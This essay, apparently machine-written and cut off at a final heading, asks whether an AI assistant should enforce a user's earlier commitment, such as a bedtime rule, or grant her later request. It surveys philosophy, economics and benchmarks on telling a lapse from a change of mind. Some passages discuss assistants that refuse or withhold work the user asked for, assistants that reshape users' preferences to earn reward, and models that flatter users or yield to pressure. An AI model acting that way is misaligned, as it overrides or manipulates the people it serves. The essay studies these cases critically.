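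Schrage proposes a written charter for the agent. He bases its authority on its author having written it after reflection, at a distance from temptation, and while willing to have the results judged later. He doesn't claim that the self who writes it is the true one. In a sample charter, a finance chief tells the agent not to treat the latest instruction "as automatically superior" to earlier commitments. When a material decision conflicts with an earlier commitment, the agent must ask which assumption, success criterion, constraint or trade-off has changed, not just ask the finance chief to confirm the decision. If none has changed, the agent must make that clear. The charter's author also explicitly keeps the right to reconsider.

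The user could give an answer of each type on Thursday, though simply wanting to watch fits none of them. Her meeting may have been cancelled, so an assumption behind the rule no longer holds. She may have decided to judge the rule by her sleep over the whole week, which is a new criterion. She may have a new job that starts at noon, which removes a constraint. Or her evenings may now matter more to her than alert mornings, which changes the trade-off.

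Schrage describes a way to enforce such a charter, called "Reflective Escrow". The agent does the work but withholds the result until the person submits a revised instruction that changes one of those four things, not just the wording. Schrage would use this only for consequential conflicts and let most actions proceed without delay.

In a separate example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any supplier contract renewal over 5 per cent before accepting it. At 11 p.m. the same person tells the agent to push one through anyway. The agent records that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the finance chief has asked for an override, then points out the conflict to the finance chief without complying or refusing. This works well if the renewal can wait until morning. But if the supplier's offer expires at midnight, recording the conflict and waiting has the same effect as refusing.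 The user's episode is similar, because an assistant that waits for her to decide in the morning has refused her request for that night.

The record may be more useful than the delay. Schrage would have the agent store what the person committed to, what the AI proposed and what actually happened, and then measure the gaps:

| Comparison | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's first proposal and the person's revision | How far, and how often, the person departs from the AI | A finance chief who changes one recommendation in seventeen accepts 94 per cent as they are |
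| The commitment and the outcome | How far behaviour has drifted from the plan | The user planned no late episodes and watched on three Thursdays out of five |
| The AI's first proposal and the outcome | Whether the AI's suggestion prevailed in the end | A manager rewrites the AI's plan, but the team slips back to the original |

Schrage compares these gaps to a heart rate, which is evidence but not a diagnosis. Accepting 94 per cent of recommendations could mean an expert trusts a good agent or a tired person has stopped reading. Likewise, three late Thursdays could mean the user's resolve is weak or her rule is too strict. She could look at the record on Sunday afternoon and decide which, without the assistant having to refuse her anything.

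Schrage has no trial data for his proposal, or for his prediction that, over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberating will diverge measurably from people who track and question the gaps. He also concedes that people may not want anyone to measure their selves, and that constant deliberation could crowd out much of what makes life worth living. He therefore reserves the system for strategic decisions, professional judgement and long-term commitments, which would cover a gambler's savings more easily than watching an episode on a Thursday night.

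### Reasons the user can't give yet

Some good changes of mind come before the reasons for them. The philosopher L. A. Paul described "transformative" experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned any other way and may also change what they value. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) uses Paul's example of becoming a parent. Before having a child, a person can't know how much she will value being a parent. Afterwards, she may prefer evenings at home to the parties she used to enjoy. Standard decision theory doesn't specify how someone deciding whether to have a child should weigh her current preferences against the ones she will acquire.

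Villiger argues that AI can't tell a woman who has never been a parent what parenthood would be worth to her. A prediction based on other parents only describes people like her. A prediction based on her own messages and the baby videos she watches can't reveal that worth either, because none of that data comes from experiencing parenthood. Even a perfectly accurate prediction wouldn't settle which set of preferences should count for more, because that is a question about values.

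Suppose the user, before she has a child, tells her assistant to keep her evenings free for writing a novel, even if she later says the baby matters more. A year after the birth she wants to drop the rule. She can explain why, and Lang accepts a transformative experience as grounds for a radical change. Explaining a change is harder for someone whose values are still changing. Callard thinks that a person learning to love music acts on reasons she doesn't yet fully grasp and will understand only when she has become a music lover. Lang says co-reasoning can support such a person as a mentor would. But a new aspiration may look abrupt and poorly motivated to an assistant, and Lang asks for the most justification in those cases.

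In other cases the user may have no prior reason to give. Villiger follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Someone choosing between medicine and philosophy may be in this position. On Chang's view, she can commit herself to one, and her commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. If she later commits herself to the other and an assistant asks what changed before she did, she will have nothing to report. Bratman would still say that she governs her life less well if she keeps switching, but that is a reason for her to consider, and it doesn't show that her second commitment is a lapse.

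The requirement therefore works best for plans whose reasons the user could state when she made them. She can justify a bedtime rule by when she gets up and how tiredness affects her, but her reasons for planning to become a certain kind of person are much harder to state.

### What the user would endorse on reflection

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which relies on the idea of reflection but doesn't require users to give reasons. Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life and to give weight to her long-term flourishing. It says Claude should not encourage excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in her genuine interest, but that reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want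 to learn how to write it.

They add that the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. An earlier statement can therefore change what counts as helping her later. If she has told Claude she is learning Spanish and then asks it to write her homework, she may not endorse Claude simply writing it for her.

Askell and colleagues also observe that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests and harms their long-term ones, and that media designed to hold attention can do this. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is. We return to such friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. A friend like this wouldn't, for example, suggest watching a second episode at half past midnight.

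But they also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and list paternalism and moralising among the things people find disrespectful. On the most natural reading, Claude should on Thursday mention the user's plan and then respect her decision, since her bedtime is her own business. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the document, acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

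Anyone who appeals to reflection has to specify when the person reflects. Kanwal and Tran do this formally, writing θ_T for a person's preferences at the end of some period and D for her dissatisfaction with how the period went, judged by those preferences. An assistant's policy is acceptable only if D stays below a set limit. But an assistant could satisfy this condition by changing θ_T. If it tempted the user with late episodes for a year, she might come to think she had wanted late nights all along.

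They therefore add a limit on influence. They compare how her preferences would develop with the assistant to how they would develop under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The difference must stay under a cap at every moment, and its total over time must stay within a budget. Lang would ask for more justification whenever the user's values change suddenly, whatever the cause. Kanwal and Tran's limit applies only to changes the assistant causes, so if an illness changed her priorities overnight, that change would not count toward it. They haven't tested the scheme, and they leave the baseline, the limits and the measures of dissatisfaction and distance for others to choose.

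Asking for reasons also influences the user. Lang worries that a user may trust the adviser's description of her more than her own, and then gradually come to fit it. If an assistant suggests every Thursday that she is giving in to temptation, she may start to see each late night that way, including the ones she had good reason to enjoy.

### Excuses

A tempted user can also easily invent a reason, such as "My meeting has moved." The assistant could check that against her calendar, but it couldn't check a claim that her evenings now matter more to her. Language models also tend to give in when users press them.

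Because of present bias, the pleasure matters more to her on Thursday than it did on Monday, while the tiredness matters the same. If the assistant works through Schrage's list, she can truthfully answer that the trade-off has changed, so the list allows the reversal her rule was meant to prevent. The assistant could ask whether she also wants to lift the rule for next Thursday. If only present bias has changed her mind, she will say no.

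An answer that nobody can check may still be useful, because giving it takes effort. At 11.30 p.m., watching is worth 1.2 to the user if her morning is busy and 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 if it is free. Suppose that explaining herself takes immediate effort equal to 1.5 on the same scale. She will then explain herself only if her morning is free. Asking her to explain therefore distinguishes the two cases even if the assistant believes everything she says.

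Judged from Monday, the question leaves her 1.2 better off before each busy morning and 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 worse off before each free one, compared with having no rule. The question is worth having if fewer than about 57 per cent of her mornings are free, whereas an absolute ban was worth having only if fewer than 40 per cent were.

This depends on the effort staying within the right range. If she finds a stock excuse that takes only half a unit of effort, she will use it every night. If the assistant questions her so closely that answering takes more than 4.2 units, she will give up even on nights before free mornings, and the questioning will have the same effect as a ban. People also differ in how hard they find it to explain themselves. Someone who argues for a living may need the rule more, yet could talk her way past it more easily than someone who struggles to put feelings into words.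 Lang leaves users with little insight into themselves, or little capacity for long discussions, to future work, though that could describe almost anyone late at night.

### The burden of being asked

An experiment with chatbots gives some idea of how people react to this sort of effort. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write answers of 50 to 80 words under eight conditions: six chatbots that each had a deliberate obstacle, an ordinary chatbot, and no AI. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six obstacles increased people's workload, the time they took, and their sense that the writing was their own.

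The design closest to co-reasoning answered only with questions, such as whether the writer had considered some other point. It added almost three minutes to a task that took just over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot. People's sense of ownership averaged 4.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary chatbot. They also remembered more of what they had written, scoring 0.78 out of 1 on a recall test, compared with 0.38. But one participant, who had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting material, found the questions frustrating. A user who has thought about her evening and made up her mind may feel the same.

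Another design, which required prompts of at least 20 words and kept replies to about half the prompt's length, caused the largest rise in frustration. Chen and Gero included a check against padding, but one participant evaded it with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. If people do this to finish a writing exercise, a user who wants her episode will probably learn to type whatever the assistant accepts. Frustration rose least with a design in which people first drafted their own answer and the chatbot then commented on it. An assistant could similarly ask the user what she thinks she should do before it mentions Monday.

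In a third design, the chatbot hid its finished reply and showed it for only 15 seconds at a time. This is a little like Schrage's escrow, since the work is done but the person can't freely use it. One participant described the experience as "I just wrote it myself." The user could similarly get around the escrow on an episode by opening the streaming app.

The experiment can't show whether questions prevent lapses, because no participant was resisting a temptation or trying to keep to a plan. It does show that the obstacles make even short tasks noticeably harder, and that the same question can help one person and obstruct another. Several participants wanted to turn the obstacles on and off to suit the task. That would be reasonable for writing, but a user who could turn off the question at 11.30 p.m. would do so on the nights she needed it.

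### Who decides what counts as a reason

Adults don't normally have to justify how they spend their evenings. An assistant that requires a reason before it will start the episode is already restricting the user, however politely it asks. Sugden would say that her wanting to watch is enough. If the assistant also decides which reasons are good enough, it is judging how she lives.

Lang and Schrage both try to limit the power to judge a user's reasons. Lang's adviser asks whether the user's values have changed but doesn't ask her to defend the new ones. Schrage's agent checks that she has named a change, without deciding whether the change is wise. An assistant could follow them by accepting any answer that names something new, even one it finds unconvincing. It would stop fewer lapses, but it would not be judging how good her reasons are.

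It also matters who requires the user to give reasons. Schrage insists that employees should write their own charters, and that an employer should check only that a charter exists, that the employee really agreed to it and that departures from it are visible. A company that makes an assistant for the public could follow the same principle by having the assistant ask for reasons only when the user has told it to. Lang limits even what a user can choose for herself. She compares submitting to a dictatorial assistant with John Stuart Mill's example of selling oneself into slavery, and thinks a user can't coherently ask for an assistant that is tailored to her but disregards her perspective.

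The restriction would be lighter if it applied only when she expected her judgement to be poor. On Monday, she could tell the assistant that she needs a reason to lift the rule after 11 p.m. but can lift it at any other time just by saying so. She then wouldn't have to justify a change of mind on a Sunday afternoon. She would still miss the episode on a Thursday night when she was right to want it but couldn't say why until the next day.

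## Whether a lapse can be told from a change of mind

On Thursday night the user may type the same words whether she is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind. If the assistant guesses wrong, it either holds her to a rule she has dropped or helps her break one she still wants. Lang's third possibility, that the assistant misunderstood the rule, is easier to deal with because the assistant can ask her about it at a calmer time.

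### Inferring a bias from choices

Programs that learn people's preferences usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. If someone smokes every day but wishes she could quit, such a program wrongly infers that she prefers to smoke. Evans and colleagues, who simulated the walkers and the doughnut shop, designed a method that allows for systematic mistakes as well as random ones.

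The method runs such a simulation backwards. Each possible walker has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate k, and a type: she discounts naively, discounts with foresight, or doesn't discount at all. A further number, α, sets how reliably she picks the better option, since the probability of each step is proportional to e^(α × expected value). The program works out how likely each possible walker would be to take the observed route, and then applies Bayes' rule:

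P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker)

The naive walker heads for the Vegetarian Cafe but turns into the Donut Store on the way. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to another branch closer to where she started. If she had simply wanted the café, she would have walked on. If she knows where all three are, she must be either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more overall than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have resisted the doughnut.

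The program finds more explanations when it doesn't assume she knows the facts. She may not have known about the nearer branch. The walker who took the long way round to the café may have been heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

Evans and colleagues also gave the program three outings by one person, who went to the Donut Store twice and took the long route to the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A program that did not account for temptation would infer that she preferred doughnuts and would treat the café trip as a random slip. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the true figure may be 50 per cent.

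People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had been to the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. Other participants, who weren't told this, more often suggested that she had a mistaken belief or simply liked that doughnut shop. An assistant that has known the user for a week similarly has little background to judge from.

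The times at which the user asks could also help distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose her late evenings now matter more to her, so the episode is worth 9 instead of 6. On Wednesday she values Thursday's episode at 0.6 × (9 − 8) = +0.6, so she would be willing to lift the rule then. If the episode is still worth 6, she values it at −1.2 beforehand and would want to keep the rule. A user who asks only after 11 p.m. therefore looks more like someone who is lapsing. But she may just not think about her bedtime during the day, or she may have a new reason to stay up, such as learning at 11.15 p.m. that her morning meeting is cancelled.

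### What behaviour leaves open

Evans and colleagues could detect the bias because they had listed in advance the ways a walker might go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such a list, no amount of watching would reveal what a person wants.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. The result is her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. Even an assistant that knows the user's policy perfectly can't work out R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. The table gives four explanations of the user's behaviour.

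| What she wants | How her wants lead to her actions |
|---|---|
| Early nights, though she also enjoys the series | She plans sensibly but gives the present extra weight |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment, including banning the episode on Monday and asking for it on Thursday | She always does what she most wants |
| To avoid everything she does | She always does what she least wants |
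| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |

All four fit everything she has ever done and predict the same behaviour in future.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they argue that this doesn't help. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The last three explanations in the table add only a line or two to it. The sensible explanation also has to record how strong her bias is and when it operates, which probably makes it longer. A rule that favours simplicity would then choose an explanation that nobody believes. The rule also can't rule out a user who wants the exact opposite of what the first row describes and plans in reverse, because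 that explanation is about as long as the one in the first row.

Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that the sensible explanation is longer. But the basic result doesn't depend on those arguments, and the possible losses are large. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function, consistent with her behaviour, by which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible assistant would.

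People do judge each other's lapses, though, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. We could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An assistant would need some too, and the obvious one here is that what the user says on a calm Monday is better evidence of what she wants than what she says at 11.30 on Thursday. Most people would probably accept that, but Rizzo and Whitman don't, and no record of her behaviour could prove them wrong.

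Asking her which of her choices were mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes only the order of the questions.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Sugden objects to treating what a person would choose without errors as her true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) extend this objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and psychologists have no evidence of such an agent.

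One of their examples is a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day is hardly a good reason to want a different snack next week, but the difference doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice is the mistake.

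Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's tastes but none of his mental limits. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent. He would break no rule of reasoning by taking it. In that case, removing Joe's errors wouldn't uncover a stable preference, because Joe never had one.

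The user could be like Joe. She may never have decided how much a pleasant evening matters compared with an alert morning. A version of her with perfect self-control would act on her judgement about the episode, but if she has no such judgement, there is no fact about what that version would do for the assistant to find.

Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also say it may be reasonable to model some people as two systems, such as a drug user who keeps trying to quit or a former user who avoids anything that might tempt her back. The user who tells her assistant to refuse her "even if she asks" resembles the former drug user more than she resembles Joe, who never complained about the cake.

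*The Econ Within or the Econ Above* tries to rescue the idea of a true preference. It argues that the idea needs no inner agent if rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, not that a perfect process of reasoning takes place inside her. That removes the implausible psychology, but the user can make her attitudes fit by giving up either wish. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result, sorts theories by how they get from what people choose to what is good for them. Some require that what is good for a person not vary with the context of the choice, and others treat her choices as sovereign. Both requirements are hard to satisfy when a user's choices vary with the hour.

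Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient, and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers, may adjust them to be consistent because she needs a consistent set to work with. She needn't believe that the patient held those consistent preferences all along. Similarly, an assistant could plan the user's week as if she wanted early nights, but it shouldn't tell her on Thursday that this is what she really wants.

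### Wants that the assistant can change

So far the assistant has only observed the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers assistants that also affect what people want. In its opening example, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

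They adapt the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, takes actions and receives rewards. In their version, a person's state of mind θ can change from one step to the next, partly because of the AI's actions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same meal can be good by the standards of one θ and bad by those of another. If no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach, they call the situation "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which θ counts.

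Carroll and colleagues use θ for anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. A passing craving and a considered new value are both just changes in θ, so the assistant can't use their model to determine whether Alice is lapsing. They also point out that an influence that seems sinister in one example may seem welcome if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same.

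They compare eight standards for judging what an assistant does. Three of these correspond to the user's initial, current and final selves.

Under the initial standard, the assistant judges everything by what the user wanted at the start, so it refuses the episode. This can lock her into views she has outgrown or lead her into a life she dislikes. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps him at it even though he now hates it.

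The current standard scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment, so it recommends starting the episode. Over a longer period, it also rewards the assistant for making her easier to please. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them once he believed them. The first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that looks at least that far ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. If an assistant can permanently change someone's wants, and the change would raise the long-run average reward, then its best policy by the current standard will always involve influencing her, as long as it plans far enough ahead.

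The final standard uses the person's verdict at the end, on the grounds that people judge best in hindsight. On the Friday, the tired user would probably say that the assistant should have refused. But an assistant could also score well by changing that verdict, which is why Kanwal and Tran limit the assistant's influence. Alice's assistant does this when it soothes her health worries until she eats badly and is content. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles this standard and may encourage flattery for the same reason.

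The other five standards try to avoid these problems.

| Standard | What it means for the bedtime rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What she would have wanted without the assistant | Keep the rule for as long as she would have kept it unaided | She can't improve on how she would have developed anyway |
| Current wants, with no influence allowed | Start the episode only if doing so won't alter her later wants | There may be very little the assistant can do |
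| Current wants, ignoring the future | Start the episode | It favours clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One set of wants that somebody has chosen as correct | Refuse, if the chosen set counts every moment equally | Somebody has to choose the set |
| No possible self ends up worse off than with no assistant | Act only if every self she could become would accept the result | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

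Carroll and colleagues put the method of Evans and colleagues among those that choose one set of wants as correct. After the method finds the walker's bias, it treats her values without that bias as the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows all of a person's possible reward functions, and they still find no standard that works everywhere. They are cautiously optimistic, though, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. An assistant might do so too, but it needs to keep track of its own influence. If it has spent months recommending late-night episodes, it may have partly caused even a sincere change of mind.

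### Weighing what she says

Most assistants will have to rely on something rougher, namely how often a given user lapses and what she says when she asks. Suppose that, before she explains herself, the probability that Thursday's request is a lapse is 0.7. She then gives a reason, such as a cancelled meeting. Suppose she would give a reason like this with probability 0.4 if she were lapsing and 0.8 if she had changed her mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lapse is now

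(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54.

Her reason is twice as likely under a change of mind as under a lapse, but a lapse is still slightly more probable, at 0.54. A change of mind would be more probable only if that ratio were above 2.3. If she gives no reason, the probability of a lapse rises to 0.42 / 0.48, or about 0.88. Whether 0.54 is high enough to justify refusing depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm her.

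The assistant could look for more evidence. Suppose her calendar shows a free morning, which has a probability of 0.2 if she is lapsing and 0.8 if she isn't. The probability of a lapse then falls from 0.54 to about 0.23. But this calculation treats her reason and the calendar as independent evidence. If she mentioned the meeting because she had just seen in her calendar that it was gone, the assistant would be counting the same fact twice.

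The probabilities also change once she learns which reasons the assistant accepts. If she becomes just as likely to say "my meeting moved" when she is tempted, both probabilities are 0.8, and hearing it leaves the assistant's estimate at 0.7.

These figures are invented. To estimate real ones, the assistant would need a record of past requests that somebody had sorted into lapses and changes of mind. The user could do the sorting herself, perhaps at weekends, but the assistant would then be assuming that her weekend judgement is the one that counts.

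### Tests of language models

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a person has a long-term goal and a strong preference that would undermine it. One language model, Qwen3 235B, played both the person and an adviser. The person argued for the preference over ten rounds, and after each round another model judged whether the adviser had given way.

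The adviser gave way more often as the argument went on. Each round added 0.35 to the log-odds that it would side with the immediate preference, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Rebuttals full of personal experience added 1.53 compared with generic ones, multiplying the odds by about 4.6. If the adviser had a 10 per cent chance of giving way, one more round would raise it to about 14 per cent, while switching from generic to personal rebuttals instead would raise it to about 34 per cent. Merely giving the adviser a profile of the person made no detectable difference (−0.04).

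In a different test by Kelley and Riedl, nine models each gave a single answer to questions about personal problems. With a profile, eight of the nine were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. So in GoalPref-Bench, the adviser was swayed by a person who kept arguing and talked about her own life.

These results come from simulated people, and the ten-round arguments used one model, released in 2025. Kelley and Riedl acknowledge that simulated characters tend to drift from their roles in long conversations. The adviser's instructions explained why agreeing would be tempting and asked for a balanced reply, which may have made the adviser more likely to compromise.

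A more basic limit here is that every request in the test was a lapse, because the instructions told the simulated person that she genuinely wanted the goal but didn't want to accept what it required. An adviser that never gave way would get a perfect score, even though it would also refuse every real user who had changed her mind. We would expect someone with a good reason to give personal details, so an adviser that responds to such details isn't always making a mistake.

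*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test with a similar assumption. A user asks for advice on two options, one pleasant now and the other clearly better in the long run. A model scores 0 for recommending the long-term option and 100, the worst score, for enthusiastically recommending the pleasant one with a phrase such as "you deserve it". A model that presents both sides and leaves the choice to the user scores 50, though Sugden would presumably give that answer the best score.

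*HorizonBench* (2026) tests for the opposite mistake, in which a model keeps acting on a preference that the user has given up. An event in a simulated user's life changes what she wants, and the model has to work out the new preference before she states it. The old preference is among the possible answers, so a model that picks it has failed to update. Every change in this test is genuine, so a model that always held to the plan would do badly here and well on GoalPref-Bench. A model that dropped old preferences easily might do the reverse. A single test would have to include both lapses and changes of mind to show whether a model can tell them apart.

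Some memory systems try to detect a change in preference by how long it lasts. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) describes one that compares a user's recent average with a slower-moving long-term average and registers a change when the two diverge. It tracks style, such as the tone and length of replies. Applied to bedtimes, the method could distinguish one late night from a lasting pattern, but that pattern may still consist of lapses. After three months of late episodes, a user who regrets every one would look the same to it as a user who has happily dropped the rule.

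A model may also follow a new instruction without considering whether the speaker has the authority to give it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in group chats, where an agent has promised something to one person and others try to cancel it. In one comparison, a smaller model kept acting on its promise in 69 per cent of cases where the person it had promised had released it. A larger model from the same family never did that, but it dropped its promise in 64 per cent of cases where someone with no right to cancel it tried to, against 18 per cent for the smaller one. In part of the test, almost every model followed whoever spoke last. A model that does this will start the episode on Thursday without judging whether the user has changed her mind.

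### How patient the models are themselves

An assistant's reading of the request may also depend on how it weighs the present against the future. Mazyaki and colleagues told twelve models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and calculated a discount factor from each model's choices. The factor could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to that. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. Others gave the same answer every time.

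*Artificial Finance* (2025) estimates β and δ for seven models and compares them with figures for people in 53 countries. The models cluster at the patient end on both measures, but some of the values make little economic sense. Four models have a δ above 1, which implies that money is worth more the later it comes, and Gemini has a median β of 1.13, the reverse of present bias.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire for estimating k. The models' values were between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people. At those rates, 100 in thirty days is worth about 72 now to a typical person and between 93 and 95 to the models. When the researchers told two of the models to answer as heroin users, k rose by a factor of about 1.6. Among real people, k is about twice as high for heroin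 users as for others, so the two models changed in the right direction but remained far more patient than any human group in the comparison.

If a model judged users by its own answers, it would underestimate their reasons for trading Friday morning for an episode and treat too many requests as lapses. In the calculation above, it would start from a probability higher than 0.7. But nobody has shown that a model's answers about money affect how it interprets users. The adviser in GoalPref-Bench gave in to short-term wishes under pressure, although two smaller models from the same Qwen family were among those that gave patient answers on the questionnaire. A model's own answers may be a poor guide to how it treats a user who insists.

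### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from real users who had made their own plans. Researchers could record each request that broke a plan, the time, any reason the user gave and what the assistant did. They could ask the user several times over the following weeks whether she had still held the plan on the night of the request. If she said she had, and nothing relevant had changed, the request was a lapse by the definition used here. If she had dropped the plan and still said so on calm afternoons, she had changed her mind.

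*Position* (2026), which calls for chatbots with an optional mode that serves people's long-term well-being, proposes training them on signals such as reduced regret and steady progress towards goals. These signals would be more informative than a user's approval at 11.30 p.m., but one expression of regret from a tired user on a Friday wouldn't be enough to show that a request was a lapse. The assistant may also have influenced how the user later judges the request. To check for this, researchers could get users' consent in advance and then randomly choose which requests the assistant grants at once and which it questions first. If users later judged similar requests differently depending on how the assistant had responded, its response would have affected the judgment it was supposed to predict. Somebody other than the assistant should ask the follow-up questions.

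Researchers could then check the assistant's probabilities. Of the requests it rated 54 per cent likely to be lapses, about 54 per cent should turn out to be lapses. It should also predict lapses better than a simple rule such as "every request after 11 p.m. is a lapse".

A study like this could show that an assistant predicts what users will later say about their requests. It couldn't persuade someone who, like Rizzo and Whitman, sees no reason to rank a person's calm judgment above the one they make when tempted. We would also learn most from it about habits like bedtimes, where one user may provide dozens of cases. A gambler who asks for his savings once, at two in the morning, gives the assistant no earlier cases of his own to learn from.

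## Whether being held to a plan helps people

Even if the assistant were sure that Thursday's request was a lapse, refusing it might not help the user. She might have resisted the episode on her own, or might watch it on her phone instead. Economists have tested locked accounts, deposits that are forfeited on failure, and other commitment devices on thousands of people. These devices usually changed average behavior, but many people who chose them still failed, and some lost money as a result.

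### How strong present bias is

In the running example, the user gives in on Thursday only if her β is below 0.75. Whether people's β is usually that low depends on what they are choosing. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 people for seven weeks of tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters. Participants divided the tasks between two dates a week apart, once a week before the first date and again when it arrived, and a random draw determined which decision counted. They gave the first date an average of 26.6 tasks when deciding in advance but only 24.1 when deciding on the day, which implies a β of about 0.89. When the same people divided money between dates, their β was between 0.97 and 0.99.

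Experiments with money may hide present bias because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, whereas work is unpleasant when they do it. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget between dates. The average β was about 0.95. It was close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. Less precise studies tended to report a stronger bias, which suggests that some weak results were never published. Correcting for this raises the figure for effort to between 0.90 and 0.93.

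In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) drew on 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) for other rewards. They also found less bias for effort than for things people consume, a category that includes television series. For exercise, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, estimated a β of 0.55 among members of an American gym.

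The table applies these figures to Thursday's episode, which is worth 6 − 8β to the user at 11.30 p.m.

| Estimate | β | Value of the episode at 11.30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Money, Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97 | −1.8 |
| All rewards, Imai and colleagues | 0.95 | −1.6 |
| Effort, Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | −1.1 |
| Rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues | 0.75 | 0 |
| Exercise, Carrera and colleagues | 0.55 | +1.6 |

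Under the estimate that best fits a television series, the average person would be undecided at 11.30 p.m., but individuals differ a good deal. In the transcription experiment, estimates of β for effort had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If people's true values followed a bell curve with that mean and spread, about one in five would be below 0.75. The real share is probably smaller, because some of the spread is measurement error.

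Present bias also depends on circumstances. Reddinger (2025) had workers schedule 30 to 50 minutes of tasks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. An episode that starts as soon as the user asks for it is both certain and immediate. Many users could keep a bedtime rule without help, but those who couldn't may be more tempted than laboratory averages suggest.

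### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

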